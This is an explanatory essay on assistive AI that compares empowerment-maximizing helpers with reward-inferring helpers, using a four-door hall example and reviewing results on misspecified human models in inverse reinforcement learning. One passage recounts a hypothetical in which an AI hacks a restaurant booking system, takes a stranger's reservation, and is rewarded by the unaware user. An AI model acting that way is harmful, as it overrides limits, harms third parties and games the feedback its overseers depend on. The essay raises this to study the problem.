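# Do helpers that maximize human empowerment fail more mildly than helpers that infer rewards?

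## Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An assistive AI system often has to act before it knows what the person it serves wants. A coding assistant proposes the next twenty lines without knowing the programmer's plan, and a care-home robot clears a corridor without knowing which room the resident is heading for. Researchers build such helpers in two main ways. One kind estimates what the person wants by watching them, then pursues it. The other tries to keep many outcomes within the person's reach without guessing the goal. Researchers call the measure of that reach *empowerment*. Part of its appeal is the claim that a somewhat wrong estimate of what a person can reach should do less harm than confidently pursuing something the person never wanted.

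### A hall with four doors

A person stands in a hall with doors to a kitchen, a study, a bedroom and a workshop, and must leave through one of them. A helper controls the locks. It watches the person take two steps, then chooses which doors to lock, leaving at least one open. The locks stay that way until the person has gone through a door. A person who finds one door locked turns to another that is open.

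*AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that infers goals mistakenly picks B. A robot that estimates empowerment opens both B and C. It ignores A because it is too small for the person, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the person's position and the setting of each lock. An *action* is something the person or the helper can do in that state. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. Someone who only wants to be in the kitchen has a reward function that gives 1 to being in the kitchen and 0 to being in any other room. The person knows their reward function, but the helper doesn't.

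### Inferring what the person wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the problem as what later work calls an *assistance game*. A human and a robot both see the state and each other's actions, and they share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates those probabilities as it watches the human. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The shared reward also means the robot wants the human to get coffee, whereas a robot that simply copied the human's wants would want coffee for itself.

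*Reward inference* is the estimation of a person's reward function or goal from behavior, followed by action on the estimate. It needs a model of how wants turn into behavior, and since people make mistakes, the model needs some noise in it. The usual choice is to treat the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better actions have exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta\, r(a)}$$

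Here $r(a)$ is the reward of option $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by arguing that if one knows only that a person's choices are good enough on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the rule as the standard model of human decision-making.

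Suppose $\beta = 2$ in the hall. Under the model, a person who wants the kitchen steps toward the kitchen door with probability $e^2/(e^2+3)$, about 71%, and toward each of the other doors with probability just under 10%. Before the person moves, the helper gives each room a 25% chance of being the goal. One step toward the kitchen raises the kitchen's probability to 71%, and a second raises it to 95%.

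Under the same model, the helper expects this error-prone person to end up in the room they want only 71% of the time if it leaves all four doors open. If it blocks every door except the kitchen's, the person is certain to end up in the kitchen, and the helper is 95% sure that this is the room they want. So it blocks the other three doors because that is the best action given its beliefs, not because it has malfunctioned.

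If the person wanted the kitchen, the helper has saved them from a possible wrong turn. But if they wanted the study and took those two steps to fetch a coat hanging by the kitchen door, they now have no way into the study.

### Keeping options within reach

Empowerment began as a theory about organisms. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv wanted a single utility function that could guide any creature, whatever its body or niche. Their paper *Empowerment* (2005) lists some narrower candidates, including sugar concentration for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which give the organism more options. So does mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player. Their paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) sums up the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

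To turn the motto into a number they borrowed from the theory of communication. *Mutual information* is the amount that seeing one thing tells an observer, on average, about another. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Think of the person's actions as a message and the later state as what arrives at the other end. If someone who sees only the final state can work out a great deal about what the person did, then the person's actions made a great difference. Empowerment is the most information that the actions could carry in this way:

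$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

In the formula $s$ is the current state, $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the state after those actions, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two. The maximum runs over every possible way of distributing probability across action sequences. The number $n$ is the *horizon*, or how far ahead the helper looks. With a horizon too short for the person to reach any door, an open hall and a blocked one would get the same score. (The 2005 papers use the reading of the agent's own sensor where the formula has the final state. For a sensor that reports which room the agent is in, the two come to the same thing here.)

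If all four doors are open and the horizon is long enough, the person can reach any room. When they choose each room with probability one quarter, seeing where they went reveals their choice, which gives two bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Four distinguishable outcomes can't give more than this, so the person's empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. When every action has a certain result, empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of different end states within reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculate this for an agent that can reach 61 cells of an open grid in five steps and so has about 5.93 bits of empowerment.

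The formula takes a maximum over action distributions because an even distribution can understate how much choice an agent has. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks among them evenly, it almost always lands in the same state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose between two states. Giving half the probability to the last action raises the mutual information to one bit, which is the empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that the maximizing distribution is used to score the state and doesn't predict what anyone will do.

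*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses the term *effective empowerment* for the same information calculated over the actions the person tends to take, without the maximum. Someone who goes to the kitchen every evening has an effective empowerment of zero in the hall, even with all four doors open.

In the original theory, an agent raises its own empowerment. Christoph Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that a machine should look after the human's empowerment instead, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) recounts. Du and colleagues then trained assistants for real users with a reward that included human empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues have since applied the approach to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), they train a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop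 where the next choice belongs to the programmer. These ways of empowering humans are all forms of *goal-agnostic assistance*, which means helping without estimating what the person wants.

The empowerment helper in the hall pays no attention to the two steps. It counts rooms and opens everything. The two helpers in fact rank the possible settings of the locks in opposite order:

| Doors left open | Chance of the right room, as the reward-inference helper reckons it | Empowerment |
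| --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen only | 95% | 0 bits |
| Kitchen and one other | 85% | 1 bit |
| Kitchen and two others | 77% | 1.58 bits |
| All four | 71% | 2 bits |

A person who wants the kitchen is certain to reach it with the reward-inference helper but has only a 71% chance with the empowerment helper, which does nothing to prevent wrong turns. The person with the coat has no chance of success with the reward-inference helper and a 71% chance with the empowerment helper. On average, the reward-inference helper does better if its guess is right more than 71% of the time. It estimates that its guess is right 95% of the time, so its advantage depends largely on whether that estimate is accurate.

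### Errors, wrong assumptions and unshared aims

Both helpers can go wrong, and for reasons that call for different remedies.

An *estimation error* is a wrong number for a correctly defined quantity. Suppose the empowerment helper simulates eight random walks through the open hall and counts the rooms in which they end. About one time in ten, none of the eight ends in the workshop, so the helper counts too few rooms. Simulating more walks would fix this. The reward-inference helper makes the same kind of error when a person who really does choose noisily happens to take two steps the wrong way. Its probabilities would usually become accurate if it watched a few more steps.

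*Misspecification* is a wrong assumption built into the helper's model, and more data does not remove it. If the helper's floor plan shows a workshop where there is only a broom cupboard, simulating a million walks over that plan will not correct the error. *Active Inference* (2026) makes a related distinction for an agent that measures its own control, between "objective" empowerment, which comes from how the world actually works, and "subjective" empowerment, which comes from what the agent believes about the world. The two differ when those beliefs are wrong.

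In the coat hook example, the helper's model of the person's behavior is misspecified. It can explain a step toward the kitchen only as a wish to be there plus some noise, so a third step toward the hook would raise the helper's confidence in the wrong goal from 95% to 99%. Real people also depart from the Boltzmann model. *Human irrationality* (2021) models short-sightedness, loss aversion and the illusion of control, which all push choices in a consistent direction, whereas the Boltzmann model treats errors as random.

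Even a helper that computes its objective correctly can cause trouble, because the person may not share that objective. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer options for where to spend its vacations, but nobody wants an assistant that stands in the way for that reason. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer to give people broad influence over things that serve none of their possible goals. In the hall example, suppose the workshop contains a lighting panel with sixteen settings, and the helper has enough power for either the panel or the other three doors. If the helper counts lighting as part of the state, the panel is worth $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits and the open doors are worth 2, so it powers the panel and leaves the person shut in the workshop.

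A reward-inference helper with the correct reward function can't fail in this way, since its objective is the person's own. This assumes that the person has a reward function, which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists among the assumptions of assistance games.

Proponents of goal-agnostic assistance worry most about misspecification in reward inference. Myers and colleagues warn that "slightly misspecified reward functions can lead to catastrophic outcomes." Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is the wrong method when a helper can infer the goal accurately, but they recommend it when inference is too difficult or when "the risks of assisting with an incorrect goal are too high." That advice is sound only if a wrong empowerment estimate harms the person less than a wrong goal would. Du and colleagues report experiments on that harm, but no bound on how large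 it can get.

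## What it means for a failure to be milder

Du and colleagues don't define a milder failure, and the phrase can mean several things. One helper might do little harm when its errors are small but ruinous harm when they are large. Another might fail badly, but so rarely that few people are harmed. Engineers use the term *graceful degradation* when a system loses performance gradually as its parts fail. Applying the term to an AI helper requires measuring how wrong the helper's model is and how much that error harms the person.

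### Loss as a curve

Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the error in the helper's model. Let $V^*$ be how well the person does, by their own reward function, with a helper that knows exactly what they want, and let $V(m)$ be how well they do with a helper that acts on the model $m$. The loss is the gap between the two. Errors of equal size can do unequal damage, so the worst case for each size is

$$L(\epsilon) = \max_{m\,:\,\mathrm{error}(m)\,\le\,\epsilon} \big[\,V^* - V(m)\,\big]$$

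A helper degrades gracefully if this curve rises slowly and either levels off at a loss the person can bear or shows only losses they can reverse.

In the hall with four doors, the reward-inference helper is 95% sure the person wants the kitchen, and it locks the other three doors. Suppose people who take those two steps want the kitchen a fraction $p$ of the time. The helper's error is then $\epsilon = 0.95 - p$. The person misses the room they want with probability $1 - p = 0.05 + \epsilon$, so the loss rises linearly from 5% at $\epsilon = 0$ to 100% at $\epsilon = 0.95$. The empowerment helper leaves every door open, and the person misses the right room 29% of the time whatever $p$ is. The reward-inference helper therefore does worse once its error exceeds about 0.24.

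The empowerment helper's line is flat on this graph because the horizontal axis measures mistakes about the person's goal, and this helper has no belief about the goal. Its losses do start to rise if it has a faulty floor plan and only enough power for some of the doors.

### Cheap, limited, reversible, visible or rare

The slope of the curve near zero error measures how much small mistakes reduce success. In the hall, each percentage point of overconfidence reduces the reward-inference helper's success by one percentage point. The slope doesn't measure where the curve starts, though, and the empowerment helper starts at a 29% loss even with no mistakes. Du and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in their simulations, where people assisted by empowerment reached their goals reliably but took longer than those whose goal the helper had inferred correctly.

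Another measure is the worst case compared with no help at all. If the hall's doors start open, an unassisted person succeeds 71% of the time, and a wrong guess by the reward-inference helper reduces that to zero. If the doors start locked, an unassisted person never succeeds, so the same wrong guess wastes an opportunity to help but leaves the person no worse off.

Whether the person can undo the loss also matters. The locks in the hall make a wrong guess final, but if the person could call the helper back, the same guess would delay them by a minute. Ellis and colleagues measured something close to this effort of undoing a mistake in a study with 18 programmers, who deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted from an empowerment-trained assistant than from a baseline assistant. The empowerment-trained assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions, so if the 26% is a raw count, part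 of the drop may come from there being less text to delete.

A helper that maximizes empowerment won't necessarily be careful about irreversible steps. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a helper that maximizes the standard measure of empowerment has no reason to ask for confirmation, because that measure ignores human mistakes. The paper proposes a different measure, which counts the goals that an error-prone person can actually attain. Under that measure, a helper serving someone who makes mistakes 10% of the time does best to ask for confirmation once before acting. By the paper's formula, this raises the person's chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%, after a small deduction for delay.

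A person can only undo a failure that somebody notices. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a co-author of the *AvE* paper, imagines asking an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking system and puts her name over someone else's reservation. She sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs-up. The person who held the reservation loses the table, and Dragan's feedback teaches the system to do the same thing again.

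Noticing a failure isn't always enough to correct it. In Du and colleagues' grid simulations, a helper that had inferred the wrong goal sometimes pushed a heavy block onto the square the simulated person was trying to reach. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new information about the goal, so the block stayed there until time ran out.

How often a helper fails is separate from how badly it fails. Du and colleagues also tested a quick approximation of empowerment, and it too occasionally put a block on the person's goal, about once in a hundred trials in one layout. When that happened, the person was just as stuck as after a wrong inference. The result supports the claim that empowerment helpers fail less often, but not that their failures are milder.

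### The argument in five premises

The case for empowerment as the safer approach comes in pieces from several authors. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. *Every model of a person is partly wrong.* Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that human preferences change and that observers cannot pin them down from behavior. Du and colleagues add that goal inference fails when people don't err in the random way the model expects, or when the real goal is missing from the helper's list of candidates.

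2. *A helper that learns a reward through a wrong model can become confident in the wrong reward and pursue it without limit.* Dragan describes developers who infer a goal that is "not quite what people want" and then deploy a system that is very good at pursuing it. In October 2024 she thought this was already happening and did little harm only because systems could not yet do much. On her account, then, the damage from a given error grows with the ability of the system that acts on it.

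3. *A helper with a wrong empowerment estimate still leaves the person many options.* Du and colleagues say that their objective "preserves the person's autonomy and ability to achieve any eventual state." The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* holds that safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values" and only has to empower people.

4. *So its failures are smaller and easier to recover from.* Heitzig and Potham's "cautious assessment" is that an AI system which gently maximizes human power may be "safer than direct utility-based objectives."

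5. *That is good enough for the systems being built.* Heitzig and Potham extend their assessment to highly capable general-purpose AI. The essay goes further and calls empowerment the only objective that stays robust in the long term.

The claim about wrong empowerment estimates has the weakest support. Du and colleagues' sentence describes the objective when the helper computes it correctly. The essay's claim is that the helper doesn't need to know people's values, which is different from being wrong about what they can reach. Poor estimates have also taken options away, as with the misplaced blocks. The essay recounts another case, from an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the agent it was assisting from entering a tunnel because the tunnel had few exits, although it led to the reward.

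Even if many options survive, the one the person needs may not be among them. Someone who needs insulin from a locked kitchen is not helped by access to the study, the bedroom and the workshop. Counting the remaining options is therefore not enough to show that failures are milder.

Heitzig and Potham base their assessment mostly on reasoning about simple situations. They also ran a simulation in which a robot had to help a person trapped behind a locked door, without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The simulation tested whether the objective produces useful help, not how much a wrong model harms the person. Heitzig and Potham ask for independent attempts to break the approach, and they name "wishful thinking", meaning a convenient but inaccurate world model, as a danger.

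Dragan argues, however, that an AI system that sincerely believes it is doing what people want has no reason to hide its actions, so people get plenty of chances to correct it. If she is right, people can also recover from many wrong inferences, at least where they can see the results. But in her restaurant example, the person still rewarded the system even though it had nothing to hide.

### Errors in bits, losses in rooms

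To compare the two helpers' curves, one has to say when a mistake about a person's goal is as large as a mistake about what they can reach. Theorists often measure the error in a probabilistic model by its *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the truth:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the true probability of outcome $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to it. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere, and with this logarithm it is measured in bits. Empowerment is also measured in bits, but that doesn't make them comparable, because divergence measures how far a belief is from the truth and empowerment measures how much a person can influence.

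Neither number measures what the person loses. Suppose a person who takes those two steps is going to the kitchen 95% of the time, and the helper puts the probability at 99.9%, with the rest spread evenly over the other rooms in both cases. The divergence is about 0.21 bits. The helper locks the other three doors, which is the best choice anyway, so the error does the person no harm. Suppose instead that the person is going to the kitchen only 46% of the time and the helper puts the probability at 72%. The divergence is again about 0.21 bits. But the helper locks the other doors whenever its confidence is above 71%, so the person's chance of success drops from 71% to 46%.

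The size of an error in estimating empowerment is an equally poor guide to the harm it causes. A helper that overestimates every setting of the locks by ten bits still picks the right setting. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relies on this, because its estimate can be off by a constant without changing which behavior scores best. But suppose the helper underestimates only the setting with four open doors, by half a bit. It now scores four open doors at 1.5 bits and three at 1.58, so it locks one door. A person who wanted the room behind that door goes from a 71% chance of reaching it to none.

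The obvious common scale is how things turn out for the person. Heitzig and Potham come close to this by treating a goal as something that either happens or doesn't, so a person's ability to reach it is a probability between 0 and 1. This makes results comparable across people and keeps anyone with enormous stakes from dominating the total. But it also means that failing to reach the kitchen counts the same for someone who wanted a snack as for someone who needed insulin.

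*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* links empowerment to reward by a theorem:

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting for less, and $J$ is the person's average reward across many possible reward functions. The $\beta$ comes from the Boltzmann model, and $e$ is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The theorem assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, reward functions spread evenly over the possibilities, an environment in which every state is reachable, and a long enough horizon.

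That inequality connects the two scales, but it doesn't address whether failure is milder. It guarantees only an average, so results can be terrible for some reward functions if they are good for others. It also has no term for error in the empowerment estimate, so it describes the loss at zero error but not how the loss changes as the error grows. A limited search of the literature found no theorem that directly compares the two helpers' loss curves.

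### Opening two doors out of four

We can compare the helpers without such a theorem in a small enough case by checking whether the right door is open. Suppose all four doors start locked, the person is equally likely to want each room, and the person never takes a wrong turn. The helper has enough power to open two doors, and the locks then stay as they are.

Any two open doors give the person one bit of empowerment, so the empowerment helper has no reason to prefer one pair over another. Any pair it opens includes the door the person wants half the time. A reward-inference helper that opens only the door it thinks the person wants succeeds with some probability $q$, so it does better than the empowerment helper only if $q$ is above one half. The worst case is the same for both, because a person whose door stays locked gets nothing.

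The reward-inference helper in this comparison also opens fewer doors than it could. If it opened its second choice too, and that choice were no better than a random pick among the other three, it would succeed with probability $q + (1-q)/3$, which is more than one half whenever $q$ is above one quarter. So a moderately good guesser loses to the empowerment helper only because it opens a single door.

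The comparison changes if the helper can try again while the person is still in the hall. Suppose each helper moves on to doors it hasn't tried, and the reward-inference helper opens them one at a time, treating the remaining rooms as equally likely.

| | Empowerment helper | Reward-inference helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success with one attempt | 50% | $q$ |
| Average number of attempts, if it can try again | 1.5 | $3 - 2q$ |
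| Most attempts it can need | 2 | 4 |

If the helper has only one attempt, reward inference must be right more than half the time to do better than maximizing empowerment. When the helper can try again, everyone eventually succeeds, and a mistake only causes a delay. Reward inference must then be right more than 75% of the time to be faster on average, and its longest delay is twice as long as with empowerment.

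All of this assumes that if the person stays in the hall, the helper infers that it opened the wrong door. The helper in Du and colleagues' grid did not infer this when the person stood waiting. Such a helper would keep the same door open and fail with probability $1-q$, however many attempts it had.

The comparison therefore depends on $q$. The helper's designers would have to measure $q$ by counting how often the helper opens the right door for real people, because the helper can be confident and wrong, as it was with the person fetching a coat.

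## How reward inference becomes confident and wrong

According to the second premise, a helper that learns a reward through a wrong model can become confident in the wrong reward. Watching for longer can make it more certain of the wrong answer, as with the person fetching a coat.

### Why more data doesn't help

A person is in a hall with only two doors, one to the kitchen and one to the study, and a helper starts with even odds on which room they want. The person wants the study, but a habit keeps taking them toward the kitchen, such as checking a clock beside its door. In the helper's model, a step toward the kitchen is three times as likely if the person wants the kitchen as it is if they want the study (this corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.1$). Each step therefore multiplies the odds on the kitchen by three. After six steps the odds are $3^6$, or 729 to 1, and the helper puts the probability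 of the kitchen at 729/730, about 99.9%.

The helper multiplies because it treats the six steps as independent evidence about the goal, but one habit produced all of them. If the person would have taken the same steps whichever room they wanted, the steps are not evidence, and the right probability is still 50%. Six more steps would raise the helper's odds to 531,441 to 1.

The habit doesn't have to show in every step. Suppose the person steps toward the kitchen 60% of the time, whatever they want. The helper considers only two hypotheses, both wrong. In one, the person wants the kitchen and steps toward it 75% of the time. In the other, the person wants the study and steps toward the kitchen 25% of the time. Each step toward the kitchen therefore triples the odds that the person wants the kitchen, and each step toward the study divides them by three. In 50 steps, the person takes about 30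 toward the kitchen and 20 toward the study, a difference of ten. If the helper started at even odds, it now puts them at $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to 1 for the kitchen.

The statistician Robert Berk described the general pattern in 1966. As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model concentrates its belief on whichever of its hypotheses comes closest to the real process, and KL divergence is the measure of closeness. With $P$ for the person's real behavior and $Q$ for the behavior each hypothesis predicts, the odds after $n$ steps follow

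$$\frac{1}{n}\log_2(\text{odds on the kitchen}) \;\to\; D(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{study}}) - D(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{kitchen}})$$

In the example, the two divergences are 0.40 and 0.08 bits, so each step adds about 0.32 bits of apparent evidence for the kitchen. The kitchen hypothesis gains this support just by being less wrong than the other one. A maximum-likelihood learner, which picks the single reward function that makes the data most probable, also chooses the kitchen, but it assigns no probability to the alternatives.

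A designer could notice that 60% fits neither hypothesis, but only because the helper has just two. If the helper may also infer how much each room is worth, it can fit the 60% exactly by inferring that the person values the kitchen 0.37 more than the study. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that, under a close relative of the Boltzmann model, some reward function always fits the behavior of a person who takes every available action at least sometimes, but that function need not be the person's own. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the model is right. If the helper acts on a mild preference for the kitchen, it locks the study just as it would for a strong one.

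### Worse than not looking

Researchers can't easily measure how badly reward inference can go wrong with real people, because they don't know those people's true reward functions. *Human irrationality* therefore used simulated people, each with one known bias, such as short-sightedness. It tested them on 20 small random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions each. It scored the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true reward function, so lower scores were better.

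A learner that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its starting beliefs. With 64 equally likely candidates, the starting beliefs give the true one a probability of 1/64. The score is logarithmic, so a learner does worse than this when the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the true candidate is below 1/64. Very confident mistakes lower that mean sharply, so a minority of them could account for much of the result.

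One simulated person was too short-sighted to see a large reward far away and walked to a small one nearby. The Boltzmann learner assumed this person had seen both and inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

Some results from the same simulations favor reward inference. A learner that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. When its model of the bias was exactly right, the learner could even learn more from biased behavior than from rational behavior. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake only if they cared enough about speed, so the learner could infer that preference from their driving.

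The helper can't learn the bias from the same behavior alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews an impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behavior.) If a learner looks for the simplest joint explanation of what a person wants and how they choose, there are always degenerate explanations that fit the data but get the wants wrong. Someone who keeps walking to the kitchen may want the kitchen and be good at getting there, or want the study and be extraordinarily bad at getting there. To tell these apart, designers have to add other knowledge about people, which can go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the earlier methods it reviews all assume a person's way of choosing stays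 fixed, which isn't true of anyone still learning a task.

### When the model is nearly right

No model of people is exact, so the premise depends on whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it does under some conditions, but that under others a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward.

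The reward function has parameters $\theta$, such as how much reaching a goal is worth, which the learner infers by maximum likelihood. The error in the model of the person is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$.

The first result (Theorem 2) is negative. It applies to decisions with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions, and any error $\varepsilon$ above zero, there is a possible person whose behavior diverges from the model by less than $\varepsilon$ in every situation, but whose inferred reward is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance. Unlucky data can't explain this, because the theorem requires every observed action to be the person's most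 likely one.

The proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in tiny windows around the actions that the learner observes. Inside those windows, the person's true reward makes the actions far more attractive than the model expects. Narrowing the windows can make the divergence between the person and the model as small as one likes, but the learner's data still all come from inside them. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ represents whether they like high or low numbers. This person likes low numbers but overrates a narrow range of numbers next to 1 by a factor of a billion. The learner sees them pick 1 and infers a $\theta$ near 1, although the true $\theta$ is near 0.

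Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and they seem right. The quirk has to apply to exactly the observed actions, while nearly identical actions stay improbable.

Theorem 3 rules such people out by assumption and gives a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's real behavior, $\tilde\pi$ is what the model predicts for someone with the true reward, and the average on the right is over the situations the person actually gets into. The divergence uses natural logarithms. The number $c$ comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters, bends downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Each observation then favors a single region of rewards.

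With plenty of data, the learner settles on $\tilde\theta$ because the model's divergence from the person is smallest there. Log-concavity means that moving from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta^*$ raises the divergence by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The divergence at $\theta^*$ is $D(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi)$, and divergences are never negative, so the rise can't exceed that value. Rearranging gives the bound.

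The bound limits the squared error, so guaranteeing a reward error ten times smaller requires a model with a hundred times less divergence. The bound also assumes that a learner with the right model would identify the true reward from the data, so it doesn't account for ordinary ambiguity about what people want.

It is less clear whether log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues motivate it with an ice cream example: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. But they found a counterexample in a grid of just nine squares, where going up is best if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up there suggests that $\theta$ is either low or high, so the likelihood no longer has a single peak.

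They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person discounts the future by a factor $\gamma^*$ per step (a reward one step later counts $\gamma^*$ times as much) and the helper assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This is proportional to the bias, which sounds reassuring, but the numbers are not. Hong and colleagues' own test grids have five actions, a reward of 3 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's factor is 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500, and the bound on the squared reward error is $1000/c$. The candidate rewards run from 1 to 4, so the squared error can never be more than 9 anyway. Unless $c$ is above 111, the guarantee is empty, and the case for optimism rests on the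 experiments.

### The grids and the lunar lander

In the grid experiments, a simulated person crosses an 8-by-4 grid toward a goal. The way there passes lava, and the person can stop instead at a safer waypoint worth 1. Thirty percent of moves go in an unintended direction. The learner must infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. Across three layouts, small divergences went with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

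The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. This version had continuous actions, so the worst case in Theorem 2 was possible in principle. Hong and colleagues simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways and others who had only partly learned the game. Again, small divergences came with small reward errors.

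The researchers then had ten real people play a version with simpler controls, and trained a model to imitate their pooled play. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually mixed in the imitation. As the model came closer to the human play, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and there was no sign of a small model error causing a terrible inference.

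This is decent evidence that ordinary human bias doesn't look like the adversarial construction, but the test was rather easy. The models improved by moving straight toward the right answer, which designers can't do when they don't know the answer. The imitation averages over ten people and may match none of them. In both sets of experiments, the learner had to infer only one number.

### Which mistakes a model tolerates

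In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) asked exactly how a person may depart from each standard model before the learner gets the reward wrong, even with unlimited data. They used two standards of success. Under the weaker standard, the same behavior must be best under the inferred reward and the true reward, while the stronger one requires both rewards to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

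| Assumed model | Same best behavior | Same ranking of all behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person always acts optimally | Tolerates no deviation | Fails even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Tolerates anyone who takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | Tolerates only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person trades reward against acting randomly) | No simple description | Tolerates only a wrong noise level |

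By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of human error, as long as the best action remains the most common one. The person fetching a coat fails this condition, because someone who wants to reach the study is most likely to step toward the kitchen first.

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless by both standards because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact in a milder result. If some reward function close to the person's own explains their behavior, the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the person's own choices do. But rescaling can matter to a helper with limited data. In the four-door hall, a helper that assumes $\beta = 2$ is 95% sure of the kitchen after two steps. If the person's real $\beta$ is 0.5, it should be 48% sure. It ranks the rooms correctly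 either way, but at 95% it has much less reason to wait or ask.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the world responds to actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, allows an error of about 0.5 or more in the inferred reward. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all behavior the same way, and 1 means that their rankings are exactly opposite. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right reward.

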